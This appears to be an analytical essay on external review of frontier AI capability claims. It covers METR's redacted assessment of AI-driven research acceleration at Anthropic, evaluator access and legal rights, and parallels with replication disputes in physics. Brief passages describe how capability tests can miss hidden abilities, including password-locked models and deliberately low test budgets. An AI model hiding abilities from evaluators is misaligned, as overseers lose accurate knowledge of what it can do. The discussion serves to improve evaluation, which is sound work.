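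METR analysed measurements that Anthropic had made and did not run the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. Its model access was therefore below AL1, although some of the records it read go beyond anything mentioned in AL3.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

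The part of the evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
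| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost two years' worth of the earlier progress. The 95 per cent interval understates the total uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Judging by the index alone, the acceleration could be very small.

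The 1.4 in the last row shows how much the ratio depends on the earlier period. Because the earlier rate is the denominator, a slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a surge. If the earlier rate were the only correction, it would have to be about 36 per cent higher than Anthropic's scores imply to bring 1.9 down to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the second case, the pooled figure would be the worse guide to Anthropic's real progress.

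According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and the newer, unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. They also helped to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose the index used to rise by 12 points a year. After six months, a one-off gain of 5 points looks almost the same as a switch to 1.9 times the old rate, which has added about 5 extra points. After a year, the faster rate has added about 11 extra points, so the two no longer look alike. Data from more recent models therefore makes it easier to tell which happened, but outsiders can't see the most recent models. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still support the single-jump interpretation.

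The scores were Anthropic's own, so they could be distorted by large budgets, favourable scaffolds and training for the test. A constant distortion would shift every score equally and leave the rate of growth unchanged, but a growing one would inflate it. If better elicitation had added 5 points during the last year, a measured rise of 23 points would contain only 18 points of progress, and its ratio to the earlier 12 would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

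METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Taken literally, 80 per cent of a doubling means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

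In informal Slack polls, staff also reported working about 12 times as fast, on average, with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under the Redwood Research formula, which accounts for limited computing power, a twelvefold gain for staff would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast. That is near the top of METR's range, so the polls probably overstated the gain or measured something other than the speed of all research work.

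### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

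Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

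It is unclear how much the hidden evidence changed METR's mind. The alternative analyses of the public index run from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement allows for anything from about 1.3 to 3. The two ranges measure different things, but they are about equally wide. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. So a reader with full access might well have ended up nearly as unsure as METR, though better able to say why. The redactions matter more for judging whether the acceleration will continue, because the missing material includes evidence on bottlenecks and forecasts.

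Readers have some reasons to trust METR's judgement. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, disclosed the disagreement within its team, and marked where the redactions affected its findings. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

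Anthropic also limited the scope of the inquiry by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report this but could not replace the check.

Secrecy restricts review inside METR as well. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they use code names for it. This protects the developers but prevents most of METR's staff from checking such work for mistakes.

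### Anthropic's August report and the factor of two

In August, before METR had finished, Anthropic published its own view of the same question in its Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's public claim at the time was that AI was making its research significantly faster. The company did not believe AI had doubled the pace, which its policy would treat as a dramatic acceleration.

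METR also read the private version, and Brinsa sets out how the two differed:

| | Anthropic's position on a factor of two |
|---|---|
| Public report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | The central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two |

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

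The public sentence correctly placed the central estimate below 2 but left out how close it was. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 44 per cent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance but not make it negligible. Anyone who read only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that the company was so unsure.

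In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

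METR's 2 and Anthropic's 1.97 use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what the same staff would have achieved without AI, whereas METR compared October 2026 with an earlier period in which staff already had some help from AI. If that earlier help sped up progress by 10 per cent and AI has since made progress 1.8 times as fast as it was then, the total gain from AI is 1.1 × 1.8, or about 2. METR's figures could therefore put Anthropic above or below its own threshold, depending on how useful AI was in 2024 and 2025.

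An evaluator with access can find flaws in a company's evidence even when it agrees with the company, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field, drawing on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, the kind of error that a reader can't detect from a summary.

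With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because it had found in its own tests that the model was incapable of such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one in the months since its release. Outsiders could also have relied on the absence of such reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

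### The terms of access

Anthropic's agreements with METR changed during the year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the minor changes the reviewers made after its comments did not alter their conclusions. But an unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, and readers have no way of knowing about a review that a company has blocked.

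On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, which matters more than the veto when a company does not dispute the conclusions and objects only to publishing the evidence, as in November.

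Anthropic presents this arrangement as a way to be accountable for information it can't publish. Some of that information could help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see everything can pass on reasoned conclusions and whatever evidence is safe to share. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. It has also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

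### Should the evidence be public?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued for much more openness several weeks before the November assessment appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and the science behind them is young. She concludes that evaluators should investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but would not have to accept their judgement on difficult questions.

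She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. Their incentives differ from those of company staff, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from fast progress. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

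The third benefit is the most relevant to METR's estimate. Someone who thinks the 80 per cent share that METR attributes to AI is too high or too low can't go through the evidence and argue for a different figure. Only another evaluator with the same access could do that, and Anthropic decides who gets it.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that publication could increase the danger. If the redacted figures show which research methods are working, competitors could use them to move faster, and publishing them to inform the public about an acceleration would add to it. This objection is serious because even a hint about where progress is coming from can redirect a competitor, as the rumour behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work showed. But redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

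Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and Anthropic accepts that evaluators should publish what they safely can, so much of the disagreement is about particular pieces of evidence. A description of how a company tests for dangerous abilities can help others test better and reveals little about how to build a stronger model. An estimate of algorithmic progress shows how fast a company is moving, but it is harder to share because competitors may also learn from it what is possible. Rounding the figures would reduce the harm. Delaying publication would too, since old training methods lose their commercial value, but delayed figures would be of little use to anyone deciding now whether to slow AI development.

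A second evaluator could also study the same records without seeing METR's conclusions. If both arrived at a factor near two, readers would have more reason to believe it, although both might err in the same direction if they hope to be invited back. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Invitations and legal rights

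All of this access depended on the developer's consent, and even a government body can be refused. AISI had worked with Anthropic on earlier models, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September.

On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's report. Such a committee can formally demand documents but would struggle to enforce a demand against a company based in California. The US Congress has more power over Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress issue a subpoena.

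Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

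The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that this right doesn't cover a model it uses only internally. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the findings it publishes could have as many gaps as METR's.

The EU's code of practice for AI providers is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as at least AL1. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it doesn't entitle any particular university or research group to ask for them.

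Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first such requirement in any US state. Companies covered by the law will have to admit an auditor, but that alone doesn't give researchers in general a right to test their models. The audits also don't have to include new capability tests. An auditor could confirm, without running the model, that a company had followed its own testing procedure, and would then know no more than the company about what a better configuration might achieve.

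## Whose skill and money decide what a model can do

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the tester lacks the skill to bring it out. An auditor with full access faces this problem as much as a university group does. Physicists faced it in the 1970s, and the argument about how they resolved it bears on whom to believe about AI.

### The experimenter's regress

General relativity predicts that massive objects such as black holes send out gravitational waves, which are extremely hard to detect. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, looked for them with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passes. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber criticised all six experiments,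 and that even Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to explain what he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result. The right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists can find that out only with a good detector. So if a detector registers nothing, there may be no waves or the detector may be poor, and repeating the experiment doesn't show which.

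Collins found that physicists fell back on what they knew about one another, such as university prestige, past failures and even nationality. He concluded that no scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people may use poor criteria even when better ones exist. Collins says the dispute ended around 1975, after the physicist Richard Garwin and others published unambiguous rejections of Weber's claim, though Weber never agreed with them.

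In an earlier case, by contrast, laboratories building a new kind of gas laser did not need to argue about who had the skill, because a working laser settled the question. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that were trying to build one. Nobody he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone. A scientist at the laboratory that invented the laser told him that an article contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes to the shape its equations required, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

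When a model succeeds for its developer but fails for an outsider, the situation can resemble either case. If the developer publishes a proof that passes a Lean check, the proof is like the working laser. Outsiders who failed with the same model then know that their own setups were inadequate, provided the model had no decisive help. If the developer publishes only a score, outsiders have nothing to inspect, and the developer can answer every failed replication as Weber did, by criticising the other side's equipment. The criticism may be fair, as it was when OpenAI found that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's model. But Weber, like the developer, was the one reporting a positive result, and physicists concluded that he was wrong.

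The experimenter's regress is the problem that researchers need a good test to learn the right result, but need to know the right result to tell whether the test is good. It is worst for claims that a model lacks an ability. A developer that says its model can't help anyone build a weapon has no demonstration that would settle the claim, whereas someone who builds a laser can show that it works.

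Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists several reasons why experimenters fail to pass on what they know. They may hide it or have no room to print it. They may also not realise that others need telling, while the others don't know what to ask. Something like this may explain why outsiders overlooked the two settings that raised OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Outside testers of AI can copy each other's work more easily than the laser builders could. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed for no reason they could find. A scaffold is software, so anyone who can pay for the same model can run an exact copy of the scaffold. The best tester's skill therefore matters a great deal only until that tester publishes the scaffold.

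### Calibrating the tester

Allan Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, thinks physicists could escape the regress because they could test a detector with a signal they had made themselves, without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but that Weber's method of analysis could not detect such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and they still found nothing when they analysed their own data by Weber's method. Weber had admitted a programming error that created false signals, and had reported matching signals in recordings made four hours apart.

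Collins replied that calibration need not have ended the argument, because anyone could dispute whether an artificial pulse affects a bar as a gravitational wave would. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison, though he denies having called the critics irrational. Franklin and Collins later wrote a joint paper setting out what they now agreed on and where they still differed. Franklin has the better argument on the Weber case, because the critics' checks had different weaknesses, so someone who rejects the artificial pulses still has to explain the four-hour mistake. But Collins is right that a calibration is reliable only to the extent that the known signal resembles the unknown one.

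A tester can calibrate a capability test by running the same setup on a model known to have some ability. The password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game* would work, as would a public model with a well-documented success. For example, if a tester's scaffold gets 13 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where Schema got 95 per cent, the tester knows that the scaffold is at fault.

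Let r be the share of known abilities that a setup brings out. Suppose a tester starts out believing, with probability q, that a model has a certain ability, and the test then fails. If a model without the ability always fails, the probability that the model has it drops to

q(1 − r) / (1 − qr).

Let q be the chance, before testing, that a model has a capability, and r the chance that a tester would elicit the capability if the model had it. If q is 0.5, the chance that the model has the capability after a failed test is 9 per cent when r is 0.9, but 41 per cent when r is 0.3. The same failed test can be strong evidence from one tester and very weak evidence from another, so readers need to know r as well as the score.

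Twenty known abilities would give only a rough estimate of r. If a setup finds 18 of them, the 95 per cent interval for r runs from about 0.68 to 0.99, and at the lower end a failed test leaves a 24 per cent chance that the model has the ability. The estimate is also likely to be too high. Unless the researchers planted the known abilities, somebody has already brought them out, so they are probably easier to find than the rest. Testers should at least calibrate on tasks about as long as the ones they care about, because a setup that works for an hour may fail over a day.

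Gravitational-wave physicists have tested themselves without warning. LIGO, a US observatory, has two detectors about 2,000 miles apart. *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011) describes the 18 months Collins spent watching its scientists argue about a burst of data that appeared in both. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that the burst was a fake, which the project had secretly inserted to give them practice. An independent body could do the same for AI by giving testers a batch of models, only some of which have a hidden ability. The results would show how often the testers miss an ability and how often they report one that isn't there.

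Nobody can certify an evaluator completely. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes evaluators by the differences they can and cannot perceive. Showing that an evaluator perceives everything it needs to would require a sharper evaluator, whose own adequacy would then be in question. An outsider can prove an evaluator inadequate by finding a model ability it missed, but no number of successful tests proves that it misses nothing.

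### Three ways to treat a developer's claim

Most people who read a capability claim will never test the model themselves. They could simply defer to the developer, on the following argument:

1. A model can do a task if any configuration within the budget succeeds.
2. The developer has tried more configurations than anyone else.
3. Whoever has searched the most is best placed to know what there is to find.
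4. So others should accept what the developer says its model can and cannot do.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) defends this kind of trust, arguing that people can have good reason to believe something without evidence if they have good reason to think that an expert has the evidence. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and people who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. So "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Hardwig quotes a passage about a layman who uses an observatory and gets a result that contradicts the astronomers. The layman could rightly assume that he had made a mistake. An outsider whose cheap test contradicts a developer's expensive one is often in the same position.

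However, Hardwig's argument requires good reason to believe that the expert carried out the necessary inquiry. A developer that publishes a score without the configuration, the number of attempts or the failures gives outsiders little reason to believe this. A developer can also search more than anyone else and still not search enough. Schema, which outsiders built, got far more from GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's recommended settings did. Deference is therefore riskiest when a developer says its model can't do something.

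A sceptic would go to the other extreme and discount whatever outsiders can't reproduce:

1. Developers choose which results to publish.
2. A result chosen from many may owe its success to luck or undisclosed help.
3. Only an independent reproduction can rule this out.
4. So nobody should give a claim any weight until outsiders have reproduced it.

Physicists seem to treat the DAMA/LIBRA experiment in roughly this way. It has reported a signal of dark matter for decades, but no other experiment has corroborated it. Boyd observes in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that physicists also seem suspicious of the collaboration's opaque and proprietary habits.

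The sapphire measurements in Collins's 2001 paper are a reason not to apply this rule everywhere. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported quality factors as high as 400 million for sapphire crystals. The quality factor measures how slowly a crystal's vibration dies away. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western universities distrusted the Russian figures. In June 1999 a group in Glasgow, working with a physicist from Moscow, measured more than 100 million. The Glasgow team had believed the Russians since visiting their laboratory in 1998, although they had seen no high measurement there.

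The earlier failures had an ordinary explanation. A vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways, for instance through the thread that holds it, but very little can add energy by accident, so honest mistakes tend to make the measurement too low. Mistakes in running a model, such as a short time limit or a clumsy scaffold, usually lower the score too. But Collins adds that cheating would have been very easy in the sapphire experiments, which supports the sceptic. Leaked answers and selective reporting likewise make a model look better than it is.

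Selective reporting weakens a claim without making it worthless. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some ability, and that the developer would announce the ability 90 per cent of the time if the model had it and 10 per cent of the time, through luck or exaggeration, if it didn't. The announcement then raises the probability to 69 per cent. A reader who gives the announcement no weight is assuming that the developer would be just as likely to make it if it were false. That assumption would be reckless if the developer were warning that its unreleased model could break into well-defended networks.

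The third approach is to believe each claim as far as someone can check it:

1. An announcement usually contains several claims.
2. Outsiders can check some of these claims better than others.
3. Confidence in each claim should match the evidence for it.
4. So readers should accept the parts that pass a check and be less sure of the rest.

A reader who follows this approach accepts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, because the proof is public, but is less sure how much help the model had. However, how easily people can check a claim has little to do with how much it matters. Outsiders can check a proof in an afternoon, but they may have no safe way to check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The approach also leaves open how much confidence to place in the parts nobody can check, so it becomes scepticism if readers place none in them and deference if they trust them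 completely.

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) suggests how to judge the unchecked parts. Goldman takes Hardwig to mean that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, and asks whether laypeople can do better. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, readers can ask whether a developer tested the final model or an earlier version, how long it tested, and whether its testers have shown that they can find abilities already known to exist.

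Goldman also distinguishes a novice who must choose between experts from an expert who judges another expert. Experts can compare what someone says with what they already know, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. Many outside AI researchers are experts in this sense. They have the knowledge but lack the model and the money, so they could make good use of a developer's logs. A member of parliament would understand little of the same logs and would have to rely on the researchers' interpretation. Publishing evidence helps novices indirectly, by giving them more than one informed opinion to compare.

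Believing claims as far as they can be checked is the best of the three approaches if readers also consider the developer's record. Results from outsiders' later checks of its claims are evidence about similar claims that nobody can check yet. So far, the record varies with the kind of claim. The published proofs have held up, but the released o3 did worse on ARC-AGI than the version OpenAI first showed. A benchmark score from an unreleased model therefore warrants more doubt than the announcement of a proof.

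### Incentives in both directions

Developers have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do in some cases and to understate it in others, so readers who want to correct for a developer's bias need to know its direction. High scores attract customers, investors and staff. Low estimates are useful to a company that has promised extra precautions for any model above some threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The statement made the company look further from its threshold than it may have been, whether or not anyone intended that.

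A developer can make a model look capable on a benchmark and safe on a test of dangerous abilities without saying anything false, because it decides how much effort to put into each test. Suppose it allows 1,024 attempts per problem on a benchmark that customers follow and six on the test of dangerous abilities. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt could then solve nearly all the benchmark problems and almost none of the dangerous ones. Outsiders could spot this without running the model if developers published the budget and scaffold for every test. A company that used its best scaffold for the benchmark and a basic one for the safety test would then have to explain why.

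Courts sometimes give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them, and readers can do the same. If the announcement in the earlier example would cost the developer money, the chance of a false one might be 1 per cent instead of 10. The announcement would then raise the probability from 20 to 96 per cent.

It isn't always obvious which statements hurt the company that makes them. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release may worry regulators, but it is also advertising the model. In November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This was a serious admission under its own safety policy, but Anthropic was also telling prospective investors that its research was speeding up.

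Outsiders have interests too. A model's failure can make a good paper, especially for a researcher known as a sceptic. A company that sells scaffolds benefits from showing that a model does badly without one.

### One model, three users

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another. This makes it hard to treat what a model "can" do as a fixed property of its weights, as people often do. An invented example separates the contributions of money and skill.

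Three users want to use the same model to repair a fault in an old program. A plain prompt costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in 200 tries, while a specialist's scaffold costs $10 per attempt and succeeds once in 10. In the fourth column, the user has tests that show whether each repair works. In the last column, the user has no such tests and must pick one attempt at random.

| User | Budget | Attempts | Chance of success with tests | Chance of success without tests |
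|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner, plain prompt | $100 | 20 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Bank, plain prompt | $1,000 | 200 | 63% | 0.5% |
| Specialist, own scaffold | $100 | 10 | 65% | 10% |

If "can" means at least a 50 per cent chance of success, the bank and the specialist can get the program repaired and the shop owner can't, although all three use the same model. The bank makes up for its lack of skill by spending ten times as much, which works only because it has tests to tell whether a repair is good. Without those tests, the specialist is clearly more likely to succeed than the bank.

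The shop owner had enough money to run the specialist's scaffold but didn't know how to build it. A claim about what a model can do within a budget is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the operator, or kind of operator, using the model. With the operator specified, the maximum covers only the configurations that such an operator could both find and afford.

Who judges the result also matters. *Pseudointelligence* (2023) defines a model's perceived ability by whether a particular evaluator can tell its answers from those of something that has the ability. A shop owner without tests might be satisfied with a repair that the specialist would recognize as broken.

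The model still accounts for some of the result. If the specialist's scaffold failed with an older model, the difference would be due to the model, because the operator, scaffold and budget were the same. Saying that one model is more capable than another is therefore a reasonable claim about models alone, provided it holds for most operators and budgets. But saying that a model can repair the program is also a claim about the operator, scaffold and budget.

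Buyers need to know what the model would do for them with the staff and budget they have. The cost of each success is more useful to them than the best score. In the example, a working repair costs $1,000 on average with the plain prompt and $100 with the scaffold. If a programmer would charge $300, the model is worth using only with the scaffold.

A regulator worried about misuse has to consider everyone who might try. Suppose the task were harmful and 10,000 people with the shop owner's money and skill tried it. About 950 would succeed, even though none of them "can" do it by the 50 per cent standard. If the specialist's scaffold leaked, about 6,500 would succeed, with no change to the model. The regulator therefore needs to know what the best-equipped likely attacker could do, and how many people could do the same.

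Forecasters should look at the best result anyone has achieved, however expensive, and at how fast the cost is falling. If the price of an attempt fell to a tenth, the shop owner could afford 200 attempts and would have the same 63 per cent chance as the bank. Ordinary users may be able to afford in a year or two something that only a developer can afford today. A forecaster who waits for outsiders to reproduce it will notice the change late.

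Testers could help all three by stating which question they are answering. *Position* proposes an Evaluation Card on which researchers state and justify the assumptions behind a test. Researchers could usefully include on it the kind of operator they have in mind.

### Two experiments at one collider

Physics also has instruments that outsiders can't copy. The Large Hadron Collider is the world's largest particle accelerator, and nobody is going to build another to check its results. Instead, it has two large experiments with similar goals, ATLAS and CMS. Each has more than 3,000 physicists, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019) reports that the teams compete, and that the collider's experiments mostly do their research independently so they can verify findings.

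ATLAS and CMS also use different equipment. *Twenty Years of Searching for the Higgs Boson* (2014) explains that CMS is built around the largest superconducting solenoid on Earth, while ATLAS surrounds a smaller one with eight huge magnets. CMS measures the energy of electrons and light with crystals, and ATLAS uses liquid argon. Both presented their searches for the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that agreement between very different instruments is strong evidence, because it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Similarly, a claim that a model can do a task is better supported when the model succeeds with two very different scaffolds. Two failures are less convincing, because both scaffolds may lack the same thing.

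People outside the two experiments can also check whether the published results are consistent. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (2026) continues a 2019 study of the uncertainty ranges that the teams reported in searches for new particles. If the ranges are right, about 95 per cent of results should fall inside the wider ones and 68 per cent inside the narrower ones. The 2019 study found this for ATLAS, but more of the CMS results than expected fell inside the narrower ranges, which suggests that CMS had been slightly too cautious. Outsiders could check AI developers in the same way by counting how often later independent test results fall within the developer's stated range, but developers would first have to publish ranges with their scores.

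The comparison with AI fails partly because ATLAS and CMS study the same particles, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic test different models. A success by Claude therefore does not confirm a success by GPT-6. A closer parallel would be two separate teams with full access to the same unreleased model.

Two careful tests of a model in different configurations can give very different scores and both be right, whereas two careful measurements of a particle's mass should agree because the particle has a definite mass. Agreement between tests is still useful evidence about a model, but disagreement doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake.

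The largest difference from particle physics is that AI developers own what evaluators study. Developers sell their models and can withdraw them from use, and an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Nobody owns the Higgs boson, and CMS can't shut ATLAS out of the collider for finding a mistake in a CMS result.
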